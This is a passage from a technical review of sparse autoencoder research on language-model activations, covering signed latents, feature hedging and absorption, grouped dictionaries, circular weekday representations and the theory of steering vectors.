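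Looking for a cosine near −1 is therefore a poor way to find the counterpart of a "true" or "happy" latent. It is safer to measure which latents respond to labelled examples of the opposite value, though the bias may have absorbed that value. This explanation should be easy to test by training SAEs on activations from text that always expresses either happiness or sadness, then adding more and more neutral text. The variable should start as a single latent or an antipodal pair, then become two latents that no longer point in opposite directions as neutral text comes to dominate.

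## Does allowing negative latents solve the splitting?

Standard SAEs may split signed variables because their latents cannot be negative. Two recent designs allow negative values, so one latent can cover both ends of an axis. Both have reconstructed activations better than some standard SAEs, but a blinded audit found that the positive and negative sides of such latents almost never have opposite meanings.

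### Keeping the largest scores of either sign

Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ raw scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. The table compares it with TopK on five scores, using $k = 2$.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.1 | −3.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| TopK | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
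| AbsTopK | 2.1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK discards the strongest score, latent 2's −3.4, because it is negative. If the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the scores are exact projections, TopK's squared error is 11.96, compared with 2.65 for AbsTopK. But a trained TopK SAE could have a sixth latent pointing the opposite way from latent 2. That latent would score 3.4, and TopK would then give the same reconstruction as AbsTopK, which doesn't need the extra latent.

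A signed latent also makes zero less ambiguous. A signed truth latent could be positive on true statements, negative on false ones, and zero on statements about invented cities, as long as the SAE's bias is at the neutral point.

Which side of a latent is positive remains arbitrary, because reversing the signs of its encoder weights, encoder offset and decoder direction leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat two trained SAEs as equivalent if they differ only in the order and signs of their latents. Their own SAE is meant to learn the same latents on every training run. They use AbsTopK in it because pairs of nearly opposite directions are a known obstacle to recovering a unique solution.

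### How AbsTopK performed

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The dictionaries had 16 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and $k$ was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 in Pythia-70M to 256 in Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels.

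On six benchmark tasks, AbsTopK alone had the highest score in 40 of the 48 combinations of task, model and layer. It did so for every model and layer on two tasks that measure how cleanly silencing latents removes a concept. In one, a classifier learns from data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and researchers try to correct it by silencing gender latents. A signed latent may have a built-in advantage here, because silencing it removes both ends of an axis at once. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) avoided both tasks because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability.

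Zhu and colleagues also used the SAEs to make models safer, by fixing a chosen latent at a constant value. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each cell below gives the HarmBench score, then the MMLU score, and higher is better on both.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
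| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat TopK on both measures in every setting. It roughly matched the difference in means, a method that needs labelled examples, though the difference in means was slightly safer in three of the four settings. Many of these gaps are below one point and have no error bars.

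The experiment doesn't test whether the latents are signed in any useful sense, because only steering in one direction improves the HarmBench score. Steering also doesn't require signed latents, since one can fix an ordinary latent at a negative value even though it never takes one on its own.

A case study by Zhu and colleagues provides the direct evidence that a latent can mean one thing when positive and another when negative. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The man who had traveled across" and "The woman who had traveled across". Latent 15741 was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in all three pairs they show.

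A signed gender latent would behave this way, but so would many other latents. When Wieciech and colleagues trained AbsTopK SAEs on two other models, practically every latent took both signs in four of the six places they looked. It is therefore easy to find a latent that is positive on one word and negative on another, whatever the two words are. Showing that 15741 represents gender would require collecting the ordinary text on which it is most positive and most negative, and checking that the passages concern men and women.

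### A dead zone with two sides

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE of Wieciech and colleagues builds on the Gated SAE, a standard design that decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. Let $t = d \cdot (h - b)$ be the projection of an activation on the latent's decoder direction, measured from the bias. Leaving out learned offsets, the simplest version of the signed latent is

$$z = \begin{cases} g\,t & \text{if } |t| > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

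The threshold $\theta$ creates a dead zone around zero, and $g$ is a learned gain. The decoder adds $z\,d$, so a negative latent moves the reconstruction along $-d$. With $\theta = 1$ and $g = 1$, projections of 2.5, 0.6 and −1.8 become 2.5, 0 and −1.8. Unlike AbsTopK, this design lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. The original version had separate thresholds and gains for the two signs, but separating them made almost no difference, and the researchers recommend using the same threshold and gain for both.

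In the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, the threshold decides only whether a latent is active, whereas a signed ReLU would also subtract the threshold from the latent's size. On artificial data, an SAE with a signed ReLU underestimated feature sizes, and its outputs had to be scaled up by about 25% to fit the data. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE's outputs had to be scaled up by about 5%.

Wieciech and colleagues estimate the possible saving with a count. Suppose there are $H$ features, and a fraction $p$ of them belong to exactly opposed pairs. An ordinary SAE needs $H$ latents. A signed SAE needs one for each of the $pH/2$ pairs and one for each of the $(1-p)H$ other features, so its width is

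$$H_\pm = (1-p)H + \frac{pH}{2} = H\Big(1 - \frac{p}{2}\Big).$$

If a tenth of all features come in opposed pairs, allowing negative latents could shrink a dictionary of 32,768 latents to about 31,130. The dictionary could shrink by half only if every feature had an opposite.

The artificial data met that condition, with 128 signed axes that were each active 5% of the time. A signed SAE with 128 latents reconstructed the data as well as an ordinary Gated SAE with 256. The Gated SAE did clearly worse when it also had 128.

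### Half the width on real models

Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768, using activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The activations came from three places in the middle of each model: the output of a feed-forward block, the output of an attention block, and the residual stream, which is the running total that layers read from and add to. The table compares the SAEs at about 64 active latents per token. A dead latent is one that never fires, and $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains.

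| Model and place | Change in share of dead latents | Change in $R^2$ | Change in $R^2$ against a Gated SAE of equal width | Signed latents used on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, feed-forward | −0.735 | +0.016 | +0.017 | 28% |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.008 | 14% |
| Pythia-1B, residual | −0.543 | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | 48% |
| SmolLM3-3B, feed-forward | −0.820 | +0.022 | +0.013 | 77% |
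| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.622 | −0.007 | −0.006 | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.413 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 8% |

The signed SAE had far fewer dead latents in all six settings. Its reconstruction quality was similar, with an $R^2$ at most 0.025 below the larger SAE's at every sparsity level tested.

Dead latents complicate this apparent support for the width formula. On Pythia-1B's feed-forward outputs, about 74% of the larger SAE's latents were dead, leaving roughly 8,600 live ones. The signed SAE was nominally smaller but had about 16,350 live latents, nearly all of its dictionary. By the same calculation, the signed SAE had more live latents in five of the six settings. The ordinary SAE of the same width as the signed one had about 8,550 live latents on those feed-forward outputs, so doubling its width added almost none. The experiment therefore shows that signed latents are more likely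 to stay in use, but not that half as many can do the same job.

Allowing negative values wasn't enough for good reconstruction either. On the same feed-forward outputs, at full width, AbsTopK had no dead latents, but its $R^2$ was 0.666, below the ordinary Gated SAE's 0.711 and the signed Gated SAE's 0.741. AbsTopK also kept a separate encoder while the other two reused their decoder directions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signed latents.

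The signed design can also fail badly. At full width on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, its average $R^2$ at 64 active latents was about zero, no better than always guessing the mean activation, and in the worst run it was −4.3. Failures usually began within a few steps of when the thresholds started to train. Half-width versions failed on this residual stream too, unless the researchers reset the thresholds of dead latents during training. No run with resets collapsed, though a few full-width ones still got worse. In the table, the successful half-width SAE for this residual stream used resets and the failed full-width one didn't, so width was not the cause.

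A toy experiment suggests another limit. It placed 16 opposed pairs of features in a plane and varied how many were active at once. When two or more were active, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that tracked both members with the correct signs, though some signed information remained. The plane was very crowded, so the exact threshold may not carry over to a language model.

### Do the two sides mean opposite things?

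To find out what signed latents represent, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 25 latents from each of the six settings, choosing ones that fired with both signs. For each sign of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. Two language models described each set of passages without being told which method or sign it came from. They then classified the latent's two sets as opposites, related by subject but not opposed, or unrelated.

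The judges reached a joint verdict on 135 latents and found that the positive and negative sides had opposite meanings in only two (1.5%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4.7%). They considered the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, almost the same as the 65% for random pairings of sides from different latents.

Other methods did no better. The judges found the positive and negative sides unrelated in 59% of 30 AbsTopK latents, and found unrelated meanings in 63% of 30 nearly opposite pairs of ordinary Gated latents. The data didn't support the researchers' preregistered prediction that their signed latents would beat the random pairings.

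The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, the judges recognised a relation only 75% of the time. They correctly labelled all four clear opposites that the researchers had planted, but that is a small sample.

A larger problem is that many latents were hard to interpret. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of latents. Even among those latents, the share whose two sides are opposites would be about 4%. The judges may have missed a few more opposites, but their errors would have to be very large for opposites to be common.

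One of the exceptions appears to be a real axis. A latent in Pythia-1B's residual stream responded with one sign to concrete, countable plural nouns and with the opposite sign to abstract ones, and both judges independently described it that way.

### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

The same latents did have opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues changed a latent's value from $z$ to a chosen value $z^*$ by editing the activation:

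$$h' = h + (z^* - z)\,d.$$

They recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed when they pushed the latent far up and when they pushed it far down. Their score is minus the correlation between the two sets of changes. The score is 1 if every token's log-probability changes in opposite directions under the two pushes, by proportional amounts, and negative if both pushes tend to raise the same tokens and lower the same tokens.

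| What the researchers moved | Score |
|---|---|
| One Sign-Aware latent, up and down | 0.83 on average, 0.52 to 0.97 by setting |
| One AbsTopK latent, up and down | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| A random direction, forwards and backwards by the same amount | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Two nearly opposite ordinary latents, one against the other | −0.38 to −0.71 |

These results are compatible with the audit, because having opposite effects is a much weaker property than having opposite meanings. If we ignore the final normalisation step, adding $d$ at a model's output changes the score of token $y$ by $d \cdot \gamma(y)$, and subtracting $d$ changes it by the negative of that. Any direction would therefore perfectly pass a test for opposite effects there. In the middle of a model, the same is approximately true for edits small enough that the later layers respond in proportion to them.

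The random directions show that this isn't automatic at the sizes tested. Pushing either way along them presumably did little except disturb the model. The learned directions did better, so the model responds to them strongly and consistently. That is useful for control, but it doesn't show what the two ends of a direction stand for.

For example, one signed latent in Pythia-1B's attention outputs is positive in passages about education-reform groups such as Parent Revolution and negative in passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Increasing a latent like this could favour words about schools over words about newspapers, and decreasing it could do the reverse. These effects would be opposite even though education reform and Murdoch-owned media are not opposite concepts.

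Geometry also partly explains the low score of the ordinary pairs. A single signed latent moves the activation along exactly $d$ and $-d$, whereas the directions of two separate latents are only nearly opposite. If their cosine is −0.8, each direction has a component of length 0.32 that they share and a component of length 0.95 that has opposite signs in the two. A model that reacts more than three times as strongly to the shared component, per unit of length, will respond in much the same way to a move along either direction. The experiment shows that such pairs don't work as a single signed control, but a model could still have a signed axis that the pair captures imprecisely.

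### Why training pairs unrelated features

An SAE's training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, whatever the latents mean. Wieciech and colleagues work out what it costs to put two features on one latent. Suppose the features have unit directions with cosine $c \le 0$, are equally common and are never active together. The best single direction then loses an average share of

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

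of their squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing, and perpendicular features lose half. The best partner for a feature is therefore whichever one points most nearly the opposite way and rarely occurs with it. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues put unrelated features at opposite ends of an axis for a similar reason.

Features with opposite meanings seldom point in opposite directions. In Gemma Scope, latents for concepts such as "happy" and "sad" were no more opposed in direction than random pairs. If their cosine is about zero, representing both with one signed latent loses half of their squared length, as it would for two unrelated concepts.

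A single latent is worse at separating two opposites when their cosine is positive. The best single direction then points between the two features, so both activate the latent with the same sign, and the reconstruction error is $(1 - c)/2$. For joy and sadness, with Park's estimate of $c = 0.22$, such a latent would respond to emotion in general without distinguishing the two. Allowing negative values removes the need for a second latent when a model stores two values in opposite directions, but many opposites aren't stored that way when measured from the SAE's bias.

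An SAE can still isolate a contrast such as gender if it gives the shared part, "person", a separate latent. This requires an extra active latent, which matters less when many can be active. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 256 per token, while the audit used SAEs with about 64. Latent 15741 may therefore be a real gender axis, and such axes may be more common in Zhu and colleagues' SAEs than in the audited ones, but nobody seems to have tested this. For now, the case study shows that one latent can separate a chosen pair of words by sign, and the audit is much better evidence about what a typical signed latent represents.

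### Latents that ignore the sign

Bilinear autoencoders make the opposite choice. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, define each latent as the product of two projections:

$$z = (l \cdot h)(r \cdot h).$$

Replacing $h$ with $-h$ changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same, so the latent cannot distinguish an activation from its opposite. Suppose $l$ and $r$ both equal the truth direction $u$, with true statements at $u$, false ones at $-u$ and statements about invented cities at the origin. The latent is then 1 on both true and false statements and 0 on those about invented cities. It detects whether a statement has a truth value, but not which one, so it merges the two values that a standard SAE splits.

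The training target has the same symmetry. The autoencoder reconstructs $hh^\top$ instead of $h$. This is the table of all products between pairs of entries in $h$, and it is identical for $h$ and $-h$. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* keeps this target but lets each latent add up several products.

In practice, though, a bilinear latent can often recover the sign, because real activations have a large shared part. For example, if true statements are at (10, 1) and false ones at (10, −1), neither is the negative of the other, and a latent that multiplies the two coordinates gives 10 for true and −10 for false. Dooms and Gauderis scale each activation to length 1 but don't subtract the mean, so their latents can use the shared part.

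Multiplying two projections could also recover variables that a linear probe can't. In the Othello network, a disc's colour is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If the network stores both along fixed directions, a single bilinear latent could read the colour on every turn. For simple facts, multiplying truth by polarity would give whether the two names match. These examples follow from the algebra, and the experiments didn't include a search for such latents.

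The experiments mainly used Qwen3-0.6B. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 groups of interacting latents and found that most concepts were linear, although roughly half the groups also showed some curved structure. They also plotted the first four latents of one autoencoder, without picking them for being interesting. One latent responded in one direction to words such as "world", "global" and "international", and in the opposite direction to "believe", "think" and "feel". They suspect that these words share a subspace but have no deeper connection.

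## When do dictionaries mix or merge exclusive categories?

Exclusive categories are negatively correlated, because a token that belongs to the user can't also belong to a tool. If two exclusive categories occur with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, their correlation is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p_1p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}}.$$

Two mutually exclusive roles that each cover 30% of tokens have a correlation of −0.43, while two mutually exclusive topics that each cover 1% have a correlation of −0.01. If an SAE has too few latents, or too few active at once, correlations of either sign can cause its latents to mix parts of several categories.

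### Too few latents

In their toy experiments with a single latent, Chanin and colleagues also tried two negatively correlated features. Feature 2 was present 10% of the time when feature 1 was present, and 20% of the time when it was absent. The latent for feature 1 took on a negative component of feature 2 in both its encoder and decoder. They call this mixing "feature hedging", and it disappeared when each feature had its own latent.

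The latent mixes the two features because this lowers the squared error. Let $p$ be the frequency of feature 1, and let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the frequencies of feature 2 when feature 1 is present and absent. As in the independent case, the best bias contains an amount $q_0$ of feature 2. The best decoder vector contains an amount $q_1 - q_0$, which is now negative. If the decoder vector contained none of feature 2, the reconstruction would include the same amount of it whether or not feature 1 was present, and the error would be higher by $p(1-p)(q_1-q_0)^2$. Because the difference is squared, mixing lowers the error whether the correlation is positive or negative.

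| Case, with feature 1 present 25% of the time | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Best amount of feature 2 in the latent | Error without mixing | Error with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| Strictly exclusive, feature 2 present 20% of the time | 0 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.160 | 0.147 |

The resulting decoder vector is the mean activation when the latent is on minus the mean when it is off. For exclusive categories, this is the difference in means between one category and the rest, which a one-vs-rest probe can also use as its direction. Such a latent can still be a good detector. For example, if a "user" latent has a negative "tool" component, tool text only pushes it further below its threshold, so it stays off. But its direction would look partly opposed to a "tool" direction even if the model stores "user" and "tool" at right angles.

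A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove a negative component, because the component never makes the latent fire more often. When the features were positively correlated, however, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing.

The calculation also implies a limit on negative mixing. The amount $q_1 - q_0$ can't be lower than $-q_0$, which is close to zero for a rare category. Positive mixing has no such limit, since a rare feature can be present almost every time another one is. Negative hedging should therefore matter mostly for common categories, such as roles or languages.

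To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs without the added latents. If an old latent had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, its direction should move along the new latents' directions. The old latents did move more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and small but still above zero at 65,536 latents.

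This is good evidence of mixing in general, but the measure ignores sign, so it doesn't show how much of the mixing is negative. In the one case examined closely, a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages took most from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which often links to stylesheets. Those features occur together, unlike exclusive categories.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix categories if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature was negatively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each took on a negative component of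 the negatively correlated feature, even though training had started from the correct dictionary.

In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

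Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error if some input contains more features than the SAE is allowed to use. The proof doesn't explain the negative components, though. It shows that, in an SAE without biases, the error falls when one latent takes on a *positive* amount of a feature whose own latent has been cut off, however the two features are correlated. It also requires the two features to occur together sometimes, which exclusive categories never do.

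A bias would explain the sign. Suppose an SAE misses feature 2 on some tokens because its latent doesn't activate. The bias can supply the average missing amount, and the latent for feature 1 can then correct it, downwards if feature 2 is less likely when feature 1 is present. The hedging calculation, applied here to whatever the SAE leaves out, also covers exclusive categories.

By the same calculation, the best negative component of "Harry Potter" in a latent for French poetry would be tiny, because Harry Potter is absent from nearly all text. Their example, which expects the latent to contain such a component, is probably too pessimistic.

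They also tested SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They varied the L0 and measured the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, which should rise when many latents contain parts of the same features. It rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

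The two measures agree on which L0s are too low, but they don't identify one correct L0. On one layer of Gemma, the cosine was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0s, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to improve while others got worse. Absolute cosines also can't distinguish negative mixing from positive. Starting training with too low an L0 can cause lasting errors, at least in the toy model with a true L0 of 11. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while those that started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right ones.

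### Combining values of two variables

An input usually has a value for several exclusive variables. Suppose every input has a colour, red or green, and a shape, circle or triangle. A network with two dimensions could store red and green at opposite ends of the horizontal axis, and circle and triangle at opposite ends of the vertical axis. An SAE with four latents could learn one latent for each value, or one for each combination, which lie along the diagonals: red circle, red triangle, green circle and green triangle.

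Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, so the one with the lower sparsity penalty has the lower loss. The table gives the total activation penalized in a ReLU SAE whose decoder directions have length 1.

| Strengths of colour and shape | One latent per value | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal, at $A$ | $2A$ | $1.41A$ |
| Independent, uniform between 0 and 1 (average) | 1 | 0.94 |

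The combinations give a lower training loss in both cases. SAEs trained on toy data of this kind mostly learn the combinations, and learn them more cleanly when the two strengths are independent.

This may not be a failure. If the strengths are always equal, every activation lies on a diagonal. Four features such as "red circle" and "red triangle" would produce the same data, so no method could recover colour and shape from the activations alone. This argument is weaker when the strengths are independent, because the activations then fill a square, and the horizontal and vertical coordinates are statistically independent while the diagonal ones are not. The data then identify colour and shape, but an SAE's loss doesn't reward independence.

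Inputs with only one of the two variables favour separate latents, because representing a lone "red" with two diagonal latents makes the sparsity penalty 1.41 times as large. If the strengths of the two variables are independent, separate latents have the lower penalty overall once about 22% of inputs have only a colour or only a shape. In experiments where 75% of inputs had only one, SAEs learned the separate values more often but still not reliably, so training can also get stuck in a worse solution.

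When variables have more values, giving each combination its own latent also takes more latents than giving each value its own. Five roles and three truth values would need 15 latents instead of eight. An SAE with spare latents might still learn "false statement by the user" as one latent, and then no single latent would track falsehood.

### Splitting and absorption

The first letter of a word is a convenient test because it is an exclusive variable with 26 values and its true value is always known. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for the 26 letters in the Gemma Scope SAEs. One of these SAEs split the letter L between two latents, one for tokens that start with "l" and one for tokens that start with "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe limited to $k$ latents and checked whether allowing one more improved it. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses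 the same test and counts a split when the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rises by more than 0.03.

A split like this does little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the SAEs, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which represents the word "short", fires there instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Silencing latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction.

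Sparsity causes absorption because it favors lower total activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own latent, both must fire on "short", for a total activation of 2. If the "short" latent's direction is the sum of the two, it can fire alone at 1.41. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off on "short", or its direction would be added twice. A toy SAE with four latents learned this arrangement when one feature occurred only together with another, but learned all four features correctly when they were independent. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

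Absorption can make an exclusive variable seem absent. On the token "short", the first-letter latents may all be inactive, as if the token had no first letter. A monitor that relied on a "tool" latent could fail in the same way if a more specific latent, perhaps for weather data returned by a tool, fired instead. Absorption also makes nested categories look exclusive. The word "short" starts with S, but the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent never fire together. Researchers therefore can't infer that two categories are exclusive just because their latents never fire together.

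Changing the width of the dictionary doesn't solve both problems, because absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider and hedging gets worse as they get narrower. A matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation alone. This discourages absorption, but the small inner dictionaries hedge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, reducing the weight by a quarter with each step inwards. On Gemma 2 2B, this did better than both the usual matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several measures, including splitting and sparse probing. A single weight can't balance every feature, since specific features differ in how often they accompany the general one.

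### Weekdays on a circle

If an SAE spreads one variable over many latents, researchers may be able to regroup those latents afterwards. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) link any two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster. They then reconstruct activations from one cluster at a time and plot the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in the plot for one cluster, and the months and the years of the twentieth century did so in the plots for others. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

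Weekdays suit this method because neighbouring days have similar directions. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, so the method can link all seven in a chain even though the days farthest apart have a cosine of −0.90. Four roles at the corners of a tetrahedron have a negative cosine between each pair, so the method would leave them as four separate latents unless those latents also shared a common component. It would also fail to link two latents that point in opposite directions.

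Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds that each have their own axis. They therefore don't count every exclusive variable as a multi-dimensional feature. Their practical test measures the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a line. If three equally common categories sit at the corners of a triangle, a band along one side contains two thirds of the points. The days of the week look much less reducible, because a band can contain at most two sevenths of seven points on a circle.

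An exclusive variable has no values between its categories, so it matters here whether weekdays form a continuous circle or just seven points. Engels and colleagues reported that times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the previous or next day, as expected if weekdays form a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far.

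Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. Moving a weekday's activation halfway to its neighbour had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour for an event, but moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, activations clustered at the seven days, with none in between.

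Even when a prompt left open which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved along the line between the centre and one of the days, not from one day towards the other. In the small transformers of Shai and colleagues, by contrast, a point between two corners represented uncertainty between two states. The weekday variable therefore seems to be an exclusive variable with seven values that the model happens to arrange in a circle.

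### Dictionaries made of groups

Recent designs build groups into the dictionary instead of looking for them afterwards. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proposes SASA, which divides the latents into small groups and limits how many groups may be active. Latents within an active group can take any value, positive or negative, with no additional penalty per latent. Another penalty discourages the use of more dimensions than a group needs.

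Their argument for groups is that an ordinary SAE has to split a variable across several latents if its values fill a circle or a higher-dimensional region. If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE needs 32 latents to keep the error everywhere on a circle below 10% of the circle's radius, and more for a smaller error. A group of two latents can reproduce the whole circle exactly. This argument assumes that the variable's values fill at least part of the region continuously. If weekdays are seven separate states, seven ordinary latents can represent them exactly. Ordinary latents can also exactly represent any other exclusive variable whose values each have their own direction.

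Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary designs on GPT-2 Small. Each had 24,576 latents, with about 120 active, and SASA's were divided into 4,096 groups of six. The comparison covered ten families, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and languages, most of which are exclusive variables.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First letters fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
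| Average absorption in the ten families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at naming the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Reconstruction, as a share of the model's performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Score for automatic explanations of latents or groups | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The lower absorption is good evidence that groups keep a family together. With groups of two instead of six, average absorption in the families rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE.

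The accuracy at naming members is harder to interpret. For each family, the classifier could use either one group of six latents or up to six ordinary latents, selected by how well they detect the family as a whole. This selection may miss latents for single members, such as one that fires only on "Monday". Even six perfect latents for single countries could identify only six countries, while six continuous numbers can distinguish many more. An ordinary SAE with a separate latent for every country would therefore score badly even though it represents the variable well.

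In Mistral 7B, SASA kept the circle of months within a single group. But a group can also merge variables. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. The design does not make the values within a group mutually exclusive or give each variable its own group.

Huang and Hahn (2025) argue in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that mutual exclusivity may explain better than sparsity why networks store more features than they have dimensions, since features that never occur together can share space without interfering. They trained a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network stored the groups in two perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, far fewer than the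 19 that a simplex with 20 corners would need.

Their method, neighbour distance minimization, looks for such subspaces without labels or an SAE. It rotates the activation space, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation so that activations within each block are as close as possible to their nearest neighbours. When a block contains one exclusive variable, its points are concentrated on a few lines, so neighbours are close. A block that mixes two variables contains all their combinations, which are more spread out. The method merges blocks that still share a lot of information. In the toy network, it recovered both groups almost perfectly.

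This objective should also separate colour from shape in cases where an SAE would learn combinations of the two. With independent strengths, the points spread over a range of 2 along the colour axis but 2.8 along a diagonal, so neighbours are closer, on average, along the original axes. This doesn't require the strengths to be sparse.

Huang and Hahn tested their method on five pieces of information whose role in GPT-2 Small had been traced by earlier work, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. They swapped one subspace at a time between inputs and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, from 0 (evenly spread) to near 1 (concentrated in one). Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents. The clusters scored higher on two of the five pieces before adjustment for the subspaces' size and variance.

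The search starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces. Truth needs only one or two dimensions, and five roles need at most five dimensions, so a block that contained either would probably contain other variables too.

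## Does steering backwards produce the opposite behaviour?

Researchers add a steering vector to get more of a behaviour and subtract it to get less. This often works on average, although the two effects are rarely the same size. For many individual inputs, and for some vectors overall, steering shifts the behaviour in the wrong direction.

### Why one vector might work both ways

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical reason to steer with a difference in means. Suppose each training question comes with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, with activations $h_+$ and $h_-$. They prove that, on average, the difference in means brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners. The error it minimises can be written in two ways:

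$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - (h_- + v)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_- - (h_+ - v)\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is the error from moving positive activations to negative ones by subtracting $v$, so the same vector is best for both directions.

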